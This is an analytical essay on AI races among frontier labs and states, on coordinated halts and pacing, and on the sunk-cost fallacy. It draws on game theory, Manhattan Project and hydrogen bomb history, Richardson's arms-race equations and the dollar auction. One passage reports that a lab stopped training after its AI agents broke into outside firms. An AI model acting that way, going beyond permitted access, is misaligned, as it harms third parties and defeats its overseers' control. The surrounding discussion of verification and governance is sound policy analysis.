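# AI races between states, sunk investment and the reluctance to halt research

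## What a race, a halt and a sunk cost are

An AI race is a competition in which each side speeds up its work on artificial intelligence because it expects the other to gain from being first. Writers have used the phrase since the mid-2010s, mostly for competition between the United States and China. In recent years it has referred mainly to competition over frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time. The companies that build those models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs.

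People who work on or fund powerful AI often give the race as their reason for not stopping. They say that if they halt, their rival will continue, and they will have lost the lead without preventing anything. A separate reason is the money that companies and governments have already spent on chips, data centres and staff, which a halt would seem to waste. The two reasons tend to appear together and are easy to confuse.

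The word "expects" matters because a race can start from a belief about a rival, whatever the rival is actually doing. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that China is currently racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. But they say China may feel compelled to start if the story of a race spreads. An argument for continuing can therefore be right about the money, or about what officials believe, and still be wrong about what the rival is doing.

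### Who decides

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes the usual argument as "if we don't build it, then they will", where "they" may be DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI or China. "We" is just as vague, since it can mean a researcher, a company or a government, and these have very different powers to halt research.

A researcher can refuse a project or leave. Jacob Coxon of Anthropic announced a departure in September 2026. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reported that executives and researchers at the time increasingly saw a race they could not safely slow on their own. But a company can usually replace one person. For an individual, then, the argument against stopping is "somebody else will do my job", which may well be true but has little to do with China.

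A company can stop its own training runs. OpenAI did so in the summer of 2026 after its AI agents broke into outside firms, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Stopping together with competitors is harder. Geoff Penington of OpenAI named antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, as one of the obstacles, in remarks that the blogger thezvi collected in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. A national government can remove this obstacle by imposing one rule on every lab in its territory.

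Governments have no authority above them to make and enforce international law. The political scientist Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that without one, a policy that works well if others cooperate may bring disaster if they do not. Two American labs can look to the US government to end their race, but the US and Chinese governments can rely only on what they can agree on and verify.

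In practice the levels overlap. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) distinguishes races between companies alone, between companies with state backing, and directly between states. In the simulation games it draws on, purely commercial races arose especially where states gave companies broad autonomy and ignored the risks. So a chief executive who cites China may be describing the government's race while their own company is racing a domestic rival.

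### Halting, alone or together, and pacing

A halt is a stop to a defined kind of research or development, and a pause is a temporary halt. Restraint is unilateral when one side practises it alone and mutual when each side's restraint depends on the other's.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay of June 2026, compares a pause by one lab with a coordinated pause. One lab could pause immediately, but this would mostly change who is in front. In the company's view, a meaningful pause needs several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with agreed terms for what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Each party also needs ways to verify that the others are keeping the agreement. Anthropic thinks AI is a hard case for verification, because training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos and use general-purpose inputs. The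 company has a commercial interest in not stopping alone, but that interest does not affect how hard it is to find a hidden training run.

Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it. The word comes from "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement signed by employees and senior executives of the leading labs (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown but did not ask for the slowdown itself, a distinction that thezvi stresses and many opponents ignored. Pacing may be harder to verify than a halt, because an inspector has to measure how fast a lab is advancing, not just whether it is advancing at all.

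### Why general AI counts as military-relevant

Military-relevant AI includes systems made for armed forces and general AI with military uses, including frontier models. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software within weeks. The software's owners can use a list of such flaws to repair it, but an attacker could use the same list to break in.

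This overlap makes a mutual halt harder to arrange. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) draw on arms control research to explain why. Inspectors have to see more to verify compliance when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike. If the technology is also used throughout an economy and its armed forces, inspections reveal more secrets. General AI has both properties, so Katzke and Futerman expect arms control for AI as a whole to fail.

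They make an exception for a project aimed at superintelligence, which they expect to stand apart from civilian work, partly because it would need the very largest data centres. The exception looks weaker than it did in December 2024. Anthropic now attributes more than 80% of the code it merges into production to Claude, the model it sells, so the commercial product also helps build its successor.

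### A game with two states

Suppose states A and B must each choose to halt or race, without knowing the other's choice. Higher numbers are better, and A's result comes first.

| | B halts | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A halts | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If state B halts, state A gets a payoff of 3 by halting and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by halting and 2 by racing. A gets 1 more by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, though they would get 3 each if both halted. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust doesn't solve it, because A would still race even if it were certain that B would halt.

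Jervis notes that this conclusion holds when the states play once but can fail when they play indefinitely. If a state cheats in one round, the other may stop holding back in later ones. People who believe that the first state to reach superintelligence wins for good are in effect denying that there will be later rounds.

If winning carries a one in ten chance of a disaster that a lone racer values at −11, the racer's expected payoff falls from 4 to 2.5 (0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 11).

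| | B halts | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A halts | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| A races | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B halts, A now does better to halt too, getting 3 instead of 2.5. If B races, A still does better to race, getting 2 instead of 1. Two outcomes are stable, a mutual halt and a mutual race, and both states prefer the mutual halt. This is an assurance game, also called a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. The name "stag hunt" comes from Rousseau's example of hunters who all eat well if everyone waits for the stag but lose it if one of them chases a rabbit.

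Whether A should halt depends on p, its estimate of the probability that B will halt. Halting gives A an expected payoff of 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Racing gives 2.5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 0.5p. Halting is better only if p is above two thirds. At 60% confidence A races, although it would prefer that both halt, and B may be making the same calculation. In the prisoner's dilemma, the expected payoff is 1 + 2p for halting and 2 + 2p for racing, so racing is better for every value of p.

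The threshold depends on the payoffs. If the state left behind gets 1.5 instead of 1, perhaps because it could still catch up, the confidence A needs falls from two thirds to one half. This supports Jervis's view that the fear of being exploited drives states hardest. Katzke and Futerman, who think a race to superintelligence is an assurance game, illustrate it with payoffs of 10 each for mutual restraint, 2 for a lone racer, 1 each for a mutual race and 0 for the state left behind. With those payoffs, any confidence above one in nine is enough, which is why they think verification could be far from perfect and still suffice. However, the 10 is an illustrative figure that nobody has measured.

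*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats loss of control as harmful to both sides, because a disaster would not spare the state that had halted. Including that harm in the small game does not change A's choice. The danger already lowers the lone racer's result by 1.5, from 4 to 2.5. If the same 1.5 is taken off A's two results when B races, A gets −0.5 by halting and 0.5 by racing. Racing is still better by 1, so the threshold stays at two thirds. A danger that B will bring about anyway gives A no reason to halt, unless A's racing makes it worse. If A's racing made it so much worse that a mutual race was worse for A than being left behind, A should halt whatever B did.

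Axios called the labs' position a classic prisoner's dilemma because everyone may be safer if all slow down, but anyone who slows alone risks defeat. That is true in both games. The games differ in what a lab or a state would do if it knew the others had stopped, and the evidence on that is mixed. In the same document, Anthropic says it expects to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably do the same, but also calls the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", because whoever carries on could take the lead.

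*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983) argues that both games are usually inadequate models of conflict between states. No government knows its payoffs as exactly as the numbers here imply, but the numbers are still useful for showing that "they will go on if we stop" can be a sound reason to race in either game, while reassurance about the rival helps in only one.

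### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind, even if neither wants a conflict. Jervis gives the example of Britain, which needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open. A navy that size was bound to threaten any other state with a coast, overseas trade or colonies, whatever the British intended.

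It is also hard for a state to judge a rival's strength in AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, can't easily be counted, so different parties are likely to reach different conclusions about the balance of power. Each government has to act on an estimate. Jervis writes that decision makers respond to the vulnerability they feel, which can differ from the actual situation.

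Fear of this kind can also narrow the options that officials consider. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 on railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would follow if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, and recommended building, but it omitted the possibility that neither would build. Removing the mutual halt from the assurance game above likewise makes racing the best choice.

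### Sunk costs

A sunk cost is money or effort that someone has already spent and cannot recover. Suppose a government programme has spent 90 and needs 10 more to finish. If the finished product is worth 8, the government should stop, because it would lose 92 in total by finishing and 90 by stopping. If the product is worth 15, the government should finish, because it would then lose 85 instead of 90. Starting was a mistake in both cases, since the product is worth less than the full 100, but the 90 is gone whether the government stops or finishes.

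The sunk cost fallacy is continuing a project because of past spending when the remaining costs exceed the remaining benefits. For example, a government that has spent 90 on a product might pay another 10 to finish it, even though the finished product will be worth only 8. Escalation of commitment is a wider term for putting more into a failing course of action, often to justify the earlier decision. An official who approved the first 90 has a motive to report that the product will be worth 15 rather than 8.

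So continuing after heavy spending does not by itself prove a fallacy. The earlier money may have paid for installed capacity, meaning the factories, data centres, chips and trained staff that make further work cheaper than it was to begin. That is why only 10 remains to pay. A newcomer would have to pay the full 100 for the same product and would be right to stay out. Past spending is also not always sunk. If the government could stop and sell the site and equipment for 6, continuing would cost it 16 (the remaining 10 plus the forgone 6), which is more than the 15 the product is worth.

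The ideal test for the sunk cost fallacy compares two programmes with the same future costs and benefits but different amounts already invested. Researchers can set up this comparison in experiments, but they rarely find it in history.

A rival makes it harder to tell whether sunk costs are driving a decision, because it can change what the product is worth. Suppose a weapon is worth 8 to a state with no competitor and 15 to a state whose enemy is building one. If a government that has spent 90 continues because of the enemy, a critic may wrongly blame the 90. It is just as possible to mistake an attempt to protect the 90 for a response to the enemy, since officials can always point to one. The government's motive becomes clearer if the enemy drops out. The value then falls back to 8, and a government that weighs only future costs and benefits should stop.

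Two questions therefore apply to any programme that continued when it could have stopped, from the atomic bomb to frontier AI. Did fear of a rival keep the work going? Would past spending have kept it going even with no known rival?

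## Atomic and hydrogen bomb research, 1939–1950

The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme in which the United States built the first atomic bombs, is the case that writers most often compare with AI. Its history bears on both rivalry and sunk investment as reasons to continue research. Many scientists joined because they feared a German bomb. By late 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany was not building one, but the project continued at full speed. By then it had cost more than a billion dollars, and the United States was still at war with Japan.

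### Fear of a German bomb

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin in 1933, learned in January 1939 that German chemists had split the uranium atom. He thought that splitting atoms might release neutrons that would split more atoms, and that this chain reaction could power a bomb. Szilard (1968), in *Reminiscences*, recalls Enrico Fermi calling this a remote possibility, by which Fermi meant about 10%. Isidor Rabi, another physicist at Columbia University, answered that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Szilard and Fermi both wanted to be cautious, but Fermi took that to mean playing the possibility down, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and preparing for it. In August 1939 Szilard drafted the letter that Albert Einstein signed to alert President Roosevelt to this possibility.

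The fear was reasonable. German scientists had a head start in uranium research, and HistoryNet notes that Germany quickly rebuilt a Norwegian plant for heavy water, a crucial ingredient for a reactor, after Allied raids damaged it. But the Americans knew almost nothing about what the Germans were doing. In *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* (1942), sent that March, Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, told the president that the two countries might be in a race, but admitted that he did not know how far Germany had got and had taken no steps to find out.

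Three months later Arthur Compton, head of the Chicago laboratory where Szilard worked, warned Bush that the Germans might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. The historian Alex Wellerstein points out in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?* (2015) that Compton had no access to intelligence. He assumed that the Germans knew what the Americans knew, and he already wanted American work to go faster. His assumption was correct, but in mid-1942, just as the Americans decided to build a bomb, the Germans decided against it because they thought it would take more effort than they could spare and that nobody else was likely to succeed.

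### What the Allies learned by late 1944

Roosevelt approved full-scale plants in December 1942. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, appointed a group to gather intelligence on the German work only in late 1943. The British had better sources, including a spy at a German scientific publisher, and by the end of 1943 they had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. One reason was that they could so easily follow the movements of Werner Heisenberg, its most famous physicist, and another was that they saw no sign of industry on the scale that a bomb would need.

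Groves agreed that a German bomb was unlikely but would not treat the matter as settled. In January 1944 he told the British that someone first had to explain away the reports of German raw materials and the early interest of German scientists. This standard was hard to meet because the British could not prove that no bomb project existed, only report that they saw none.

Officials began to speak of the race in the past tense before they had proof that it was over. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told leading congressmen that the country was probably in a race. In June he told some of the same men that it had been in a serious one. Allied troops took Strasbourg in November. Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of a mission that followed the armies into German laboratories, found a large collection of papers there and concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was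 unlikely to have one in a reasonable time.

Groves seems to have held out until the Allies had seized the German materials and scientists in the spring of 1945. Wellerstein remarks that the uncertainty was convenient for someone like Groves, since the prospect of even a late German bomb was terrible enough that it could justify nearly anything. *The Early Days of Pugwash*, a *Physics Today* history of the scientists' peace conferences, notes that the project did not slow down after Germany surrendered either, which the uncertainty cannot explain.

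### Why the scientists stayed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, was the only scientist to leave once the German danger had faded. He had joined because he believed the Allies could stop Germany from using a bomb only by having one themselves. *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005) reproduces a passage in which Rotblat says he never envisaged that the Allies would use theirs.

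*Rotblat Account*, an extract from Rotblat's 1985 article "Leaving the Bomb Project", describes how that reason ceased to hold. At dinner in March 1944, Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies and were losing thousands of people a day fighting Germany. Rotblat also reasoned that if the Americans needed so long to build a bomb, the Germans were unlikely to build one first. When it became clear towards the end of 1944 that Germany had given up its bomb project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

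Security officers had meanwhile compiled a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat refuted it without much trouble, but the intelligence chief still forbade him to discuss his reasons with anyone. The agreed story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. His colleagues therefore never heard the case for leaving from the one man who acted on it. (His biographer, Andrew Brown, discusses other factors that may have contributed to the departure.)

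Rotblat pieced together why the other scientists stayed from conversations before and long after he left. The most common reason was curiosity about whether their calculations would prove correct. These scientists thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that all these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let someone else decide how their work would be used.

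This list includes neither a new rival nor the money already spent. It is one man's account from four decades later and covers only scientists, who did not have to defend the budget.

### Two billion dollars

OSTI, the scientific information office of the US Department of Energy, puts the government's investment in the Manhattan Project at more than $2 billion. In its peak year the project took about 0.4% of national output. The War Department drew the money from the army engineers and from a fund for speeding up production, and told a few members of Congress in closed sessions that a secret project needed it.

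Fear of a congressional investigation had at first held the work back. Szilard recalls that in June 1940 the chairman of the government's uranium committee dissolved a group of scientific advisers at its first meeting. The chairman reasoned that if the government spent half a million dollars and a chain reaction proved impossible, Congress might investigate, and it would then be awkward that some of the advisers were foreigners or recent citizens. By Szilard's account, American work on uranium then stopped for six months.

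Five years later the government had spent thousands of times as much, and the threat of an investigation had become a reason to make the project succeed. In a *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) dated 25 February, Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, wrote that members of Congress were growing restless about the project's size and cost and about how little they were told. It employed about 120,000 people, and there were rumours of great waste. Patterson's department had told a House subcommittee that it had spent $1.2 billion. Congressman Engel threatened to demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson suggested showing him a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which should satisfy Engel for the time being.

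Six days later James Byrnes, the director of war mobilization, sent Roosevelt his own memorandum. He put the spending at nearly $2 billion, with no assurance yet that the plants would produce anything, and warned that a failed project would face "relentless investigation and criticism" (quoted in Makhijani 2015, *From Pearl Harbor to Hiroshima*). He asked for independent scientists to examine whether continuing was justified, rather than concluding that the government had to continue. He also observed that even eminent scientists may carry on with a project because they are unwilling to admit that it has failed.

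The money was a sunk cost for the country, but the officials who had approved it still faced an investigation, and a working bomb would spare them the worst of it. Officials in that position can escalate a commitment while judging their own interests correctly.

Byrnes made the argument to Szilard directly. With Germany nearly beaten, Szilard had begun to ask what purpose the bomb now served, and had written a memorandum for Roosevelt, who died before it reached him. President Truman's staff sent Szilard to see Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state. Szilard urged him not to reveal the bomb until the government had decided on a postwar policy, and pointed out that even a test would reveal it. Byrnes replied that the country had spent two billion dollars and Congress would want to know what it had got for the money. He asked how anyone would persuade Congress to fund atomic research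 without showing "results for the money which has been spent already".

This is good evidence that Byrnes, a senior politician, was thinking about past spending, though it comes from an interview that Szilard recorded years later. It is weaker evidence of the sunk-cost fallacy, because Byrnes was partly thinking of future budgets, and Szilard, who wanted to keep the wartime research teams together, saw his point. They were also arguing about whether to test and use the bomb, and neither man was proposing to stop building it.

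### Japan and the Soviet Union

The war with Japan was a stronger reason to finish the bomb, and planners were considering Japan as a target long before Germany dropped out. At a meeting in May 1943 they chose the Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific, as the first target. According to IEER, a research institute on energy and the environment, they thought the Japanese were less likely than the Germans to learn anything from the weapon. In a 1995 article, Makhijani quotes Groves telling Stimson in April 1945 that the target "was always expected to be Japan". Groves later gave a rather different account in Time's *The Bomb That Didn't Drop*, recalling that in December 1944 Roosevelt was ready to use the bomb on Germany if the fighting in Europe reached a stalemate. In both accounts the bomb was meant for use in the war, so the failure of the German project did little to reduce its value.

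In April 1945, Groves wrote that the purpose of the bomb project was to win the war sooner, with fewer American deaths and at less expense. *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* does not mention a German bomb in its statement of purpose. According to Makhijani, Army planners expected an invasion of Japan to kill between 25,000 and 46,000 Americans and thought a figure of half a million far too high. Most of the money for the bomb had already been spent, so the remaining cost looked small even against the lower estimates. The government therefore had good reason to finish on future costs and benefits alone. This calculation leaves out the people the bomb would kill, who mattered a good deal to some of the scientists.

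The Soviet Union provided another motive. Groves argued in his memorandum that the United States would be much safer if it kept its lead in atomic weapons, and Byrnes told Szilard that a display of American power might make the Soviets "more manageable" in eastern Europe. Yet Byrnes also said, on Groves's authority, that there was no uranium in Russia. If he believed this, he was hoping for a monopoly and did not think he was in a close race.

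Once Germany was no longer a rival, the project had other purposes, none of which required a rival that was building a bomb. Past spending added to the pressure to show results. Nobody can say whether that spending alone would have kept the work going, because it was never the only reason to continue.

### What the objectors asked for

The scientists who objected in 1945 mostly tried to restrict the bomb's use, not to halt research. In June a committee at the Chicago laboratory, led by the refugee physicist James Franck, warned that a surprise attack on Japan might make an arms race with the Soviet Union impossible to prevent. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) calls the committee's report the seminal document on nuclear arms control. The committee wanted the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place first. It also foresaw that Congress and the public might "demand a return for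 their money" (Foreign Policy In Focus, *One of Hiroshima’s Objectives*).

The Interim Committee, Stimson's advisory group on the bomb, asked four leading physicists, including Fermi and Compton, about demonstrating the weapon. On 16 June they reported that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. Five days later, according to Teaching American History's *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*, the committee recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, against a military site or war plant surrounded by homes.

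Szilard then collected about 70 signatures for a petition to Truman. It asked him not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender, and to make the decision himself. It also warned that if rival powers held such weapons without any control, their cities would be in constant danger of sudden destruction. The petition did not reach Truman before the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In January 1944, however, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, Szilard had urged Bush to speed up work on the bomb, arguing that people would not make the sacrifices that peace required unless they had seen the weapon used in the war.

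The spending came up again after the war. On 3 October 1945, in a message that the Truman Library reproduces, Truman told Congress that the "enormous investment" had given the country two vast industrial plants and many associated works. He was arguing from the capacity the country now had, which would have been a good argument regardless of the two billion dollars already spent.

### The hydrogen bomb

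A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion in a form of hydrogen, and can be hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic bomb alone. The physicist Edward Teller had long wanted to build one. He told Fermi in October 1945 that if the weapon was possible, Americans could delay it by some years but not prevent it. The question became urgent when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, a 1975 article by the physicist Herbert York, discusses the test alongside other recent shocks, including the communist coup in Czechoslovakia, the Berlin blockade and the communist advance in China.

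The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that now ran the bomb programme, asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, answered on 30 October that none of the eight members present would endorse one. The members were not against nuclear weapons in general, and in the same report they called for more work on tactical atomic bombs and said that production of bomb material might be too low.

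The members gave the project a better than even chance of producing a weapon within five years, but they objected to the weapon itself. Once it could be ignited, its power would be limited only by the size of what could be delivered, and it would destroy hundreds of square miles. The six members of the majority thought it "might become a weapon of genocide".

The majority wanted an unqualified commitment never to build the hydrogen bomb, whatever the Soviet Union did. They doubted that the Soviets would succeed within a decade, and thought that an American programme would not deter them from trying. If the Soviets did build and use one, the large American stock of atomic bombs could do comparable damage in return. In the two-state game, the state left behind would therefore lose little. The majority also thought that owning the weapon would turn world opinion against the United States, so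 even being the only state to have it was unattractive. A state with those payoffs can halt even if it has no confidence that its rival will do the same.

Fermi and Rabi, the minority, proposed that the United States declare the weapon wrong and invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because other countries would very probably detect a test. The full report makes this more plausible, since it found no way short of a test to establish whether a design worked. A state that cheated in secret would still have to run a test, and very probably be detected, before it could rely on the weapon.

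Supporters of the hydrogen bomb thought it would be dangerous to fall behind the Soviet Union. The military chiefs held that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not. Lewis Strauss, one of the five Atomic Energy commissioners, argued that the country had to be as completely armed as any possible enemy. The commissioners disagreed, and the Atomic Energy Commission (1949) told Truman that it could not settle the question.

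On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. According to participants, the final meeting lasted only a few minutes. Truman asked his advisers whether the Russians could build the weapon. They said yes, and he replied that the United States had no choice. By that reasoning, the Soviet ability to build the bomb was enough to justify continuing, regardless of what the Soviet Union was doing or might have agreed to.

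In this case the rival did have a programme, and York found that both countries made theirs a high priority at about the same time, in late 1949 and early 1950, after years of study. The United States tested a full-scale device in November 1952. The Soviet Union did so in November 1955, after testing a smaller, partly thermonuclear bomb in 1953. The committee had therefore been too hopeful about the decade. York still sided with it on the whole, and Scientific American summed up his article by calling the committee's opposition "basically correct".

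The United States never offered the minority's pledge, so nobody can know whether it would have worked. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. That is a serious objection to relying on Soviet goodwill, but a weaker one to the majority's position, which did not depend on it.

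Past spending explains little of the US decision to pursue the hydrogen bomb, because fear of a rival was enough to motivate it. The government had put relatively little money into the weapon by 1949, so it had no great investment to justify, although the laboratories and plants built during the war made starting cheaper.

Oppenheimer later described a motive besides rivalry and money, the technical appeal of the work. In 1954 the government held a hearing on whether to withdraw his security clearance, partly because of his advice on the hydrogen bomb. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* prints an exchange in which he says that the opposition was never unqualified and permanent, then concedes that he had signed a statement that the bomb should never be produced. At the same hearing he said his resistance had faded because the 1949 design was a tortured thing, but by 1951 Teller and the mathematician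 Stanislaw Ulam had found a much better one. When scientists see something "technically sweet", he said, they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded. He said the same had been true of the atomic bomb, which fits the curiosity that Rotblat found among his colleagues.

### Mistaken beliefs about a race

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risks, argues that the Manhattan Project shows why people should make sure a race exists before joining it. In his view, Szilard and his colleagues sped up the arrival of nuclear weapons, perhaps by a decade, to beat a German project that barely existed.

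Belfield's other example is the missile gap. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American intelligence predicted that the Soviets would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by about 1960, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst at the RAND Corporation, which advised the US Air Force, worked 70-hour weeks on how to prevent such an attack. In 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet force at four missiles, when the United States had about forty. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had been bluffing when he boasted that his country was turning out missiles like sausages. Ellsberg concluded that he had spent years on an illusory threat. He also noticed that the Soviets had passed up their one chance to build a force capable of a first strike, which cast doubt on what everyone at RAND had assumed about Soviet aims.

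In *Why policymakers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, Belfield and a co-author draw the general lesson that such fears "can be overblown and costly". This would be an unfair judgement on the scientists of 1939, who could not know what German laboratories were doing, and Belfield accepts that they were arguably right to act as they did. Preparing for a German bomb that never came would waste money and bring a terrible weapon into the world early, but failing to prepare for one that did come might have left Hitler as the only leader who had it.

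The argument is stronger for the years that followed, because some of the ignorance was avoidable. In March 1942 Bush had not tried to find out about the German programme, and the Americans approved their factories about a year before Groves set up his intelligence group. During the missile gap, the army and navy doubted the air force's high estimates, but secrecy hid the disagreement from most people who might have pursued it. Investigating further would have cost very little compared with a bomb project or a missile force.

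Better information about rivals did not stop the Manhattan Project or American missile building. The Manhattan Project continued after the German programme ended, and the United States did not slow its missile building when it learned that it was far ahead. A false belief about a rival can explain why a programme starts while explaining little about why it continues.

Governments also underestimate how quickly their rivals can build a weapon. American officials expected the Soviet Union to take much longer than it did to build an atomic bomb. The Soviets tested one four years after Byrnes assured Szilard that Russia had no uranium.

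## Theories of arms races and of sunk costs, 1960–2018

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician and pacifist who pioneered mathematical weather forecasting, was working on a theory of arms races before the atomic bomb existed. The theory reached most readers only in 1960, seven years after his death, when a publisher brought out his books on war.

### Richardson's equations

Richardson described two states with a pair of equations, in which x is the amount of arms that state A holds and y the amount that state B holds:

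dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of the first equation is the rate at which A's arms grow. A builds faster the more arms B has, and k measures how strongly A reacts. The term ax stands for cost and fatigue, which slow A down more as its own stock grows. The constant g stands for A's grievances against B, which push A to arm even if B has no arms. A negative g stands for goodwill. In the second equation, l, b and h are the corresponding constants for B.

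Suppose two identical states start with no arms and each has a grievance of 10. In the first case, each state adds 20% of its rival's stock each year and drops 40% of its own (k and l are 0.2, a and b are 0.4). In the second case, each adds 40% of its rival's stock and drops 20% of its own (k and l are 0.4, a and b are 0.2). Calculated one year at a time, each state's stock grows as follows.

| Year | Cost outweighs fear | Fear outweighs cost |
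|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 18 | 22 |
| 3 | 24 | 36 |
| 10 | 45 | 260 |
| 20 | 49 | 1,867 |

The first race settles at 50, where each state adds 10 out of fear and 10 out of grievance and drops 20 because of the cost. The second race has no such level, because every increase provokes more building than the cost prevents. In general, states with grievances reach a stable level if ab is greater than kl.

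If each state in the second case has goodwill of 10 instead of a grievance, the outcome depends on how many arms they start with. Two states that start with 60 each will still arm without limit, but two that start with 40 each will disarm completely within nine years. A cut by one state can prevent the race. If both hold 60 and A cuts its stock to 30, a year later A holds 38 and B holds 50, and both stocks then fall to zero over about a decade. Unilateral restraint works here because B responds automatically to A's arms, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma B considers whether it could exploit A's weakness and chooses to race.

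Richardson described his equations as showing what people would do if they did not stop to think. Mathematicians are still extending them. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds a delay between one state's build-up and the other's response. In the original equations, a state that already has a large stock of arms is slower to add to it, which is the opposite of the sunk cost fallacy.

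### The dollar auction

Shubik (1971), in *The Dollar Auction game*, described a contest in which the players choose their moves. An auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder also has to pay their own bid and gets nothing. A bidder who is behind can either quit or bid five cents more than the leader.

| A's bid so far | B's bid | A's result from quitting | A's result from raising, if B then quits |
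|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | $0.25 | −$0.20 | +$0.70 |
| $0.45 | $0.50 | −$0.45 | +$0.45 |
| $0.95 | $1.00 | −$0.95 | −$0.05 |
| $1.95 | $2.00 | −$1.95 | −$1.05 |

In every row, raising costs A ten cents more than quitting and wins a dollar if B quits. A therefore does better on average by raising whenever the chance that B will quit is above one in ten. *The Nuclear Arms Race and the Theory of Social Traps* (Costanza, 1984) works out this threshold for the moment when the bidding passes a dollar. B can reason the same way on the next turn. If A gives up at $1.95 and B wins with $2.00, A has lost $1.95, B has lost $1.00 and the auctioneer has made $2.95.

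This can happen without either bidder committing the sunk cost fallacy. A's bid of 95 cents matters only because A can now take the lead for ten cents more, while a newcomer would have to pay $1.05. Earlier bids reduce the cost of continuing, as installed capacity does for a firm.

Shubik recommended playing the dollar auction at a party, when spirits are high and people are slow to calculate. Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) quotes his report that total payments of three to five dollars were not uncommon. Teger (1980), in *Too Much Invested to Quit*, studied the auction in laboratories and classrooms. People joined for many different reasons, but as the bids approached a dollar, their reasons for staying became much more alike. Only one of these reasons, getting their money back, concerned sunk costs; the others were to show that they were the best, avoid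 the stigma of quitting and punish the other bidder.

According to Costanza's review of the experiments, bidders at this stage felt that the other person was forcing them to continue and must be crazy, and did not see that the other bidder was under the same pressure. Undergraduates, professors and trainee military officers all bid in much the same way, though in the officers' classes the audience cheered the bidders on and asked for more auctions. Some experts on game theory bid more than a dollar. Hafenbrädl and Woike, in *Competitive Escalation and Interventions*, later found that most people, including experienced managers, escalated and lost money unless the experimenters intervened.

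Costanza thought the superpowers were in the same trap, having bid far more for security and global dominance than these were worth. He admitted that nobody knows what that prize is worth, but he expected the uncertainty to make the trap worse. A more serious difference is that the loser of an auction gets nothing for its bid, while a state that comes second in an arms race still has its weapons. These may be enough to deter the winner, as Oppenheimer's committee argued in 1949 about the American stock of atomic bombs.

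### The solution for rational bidders

O'Neill's *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction* (1986) shows how two rational bidders would act. They bid in nickels, cannot make deals or threats, and do not bid when it would leave them no better off. If each has $2.50, the first should open with 60 cents and the second should drop out.

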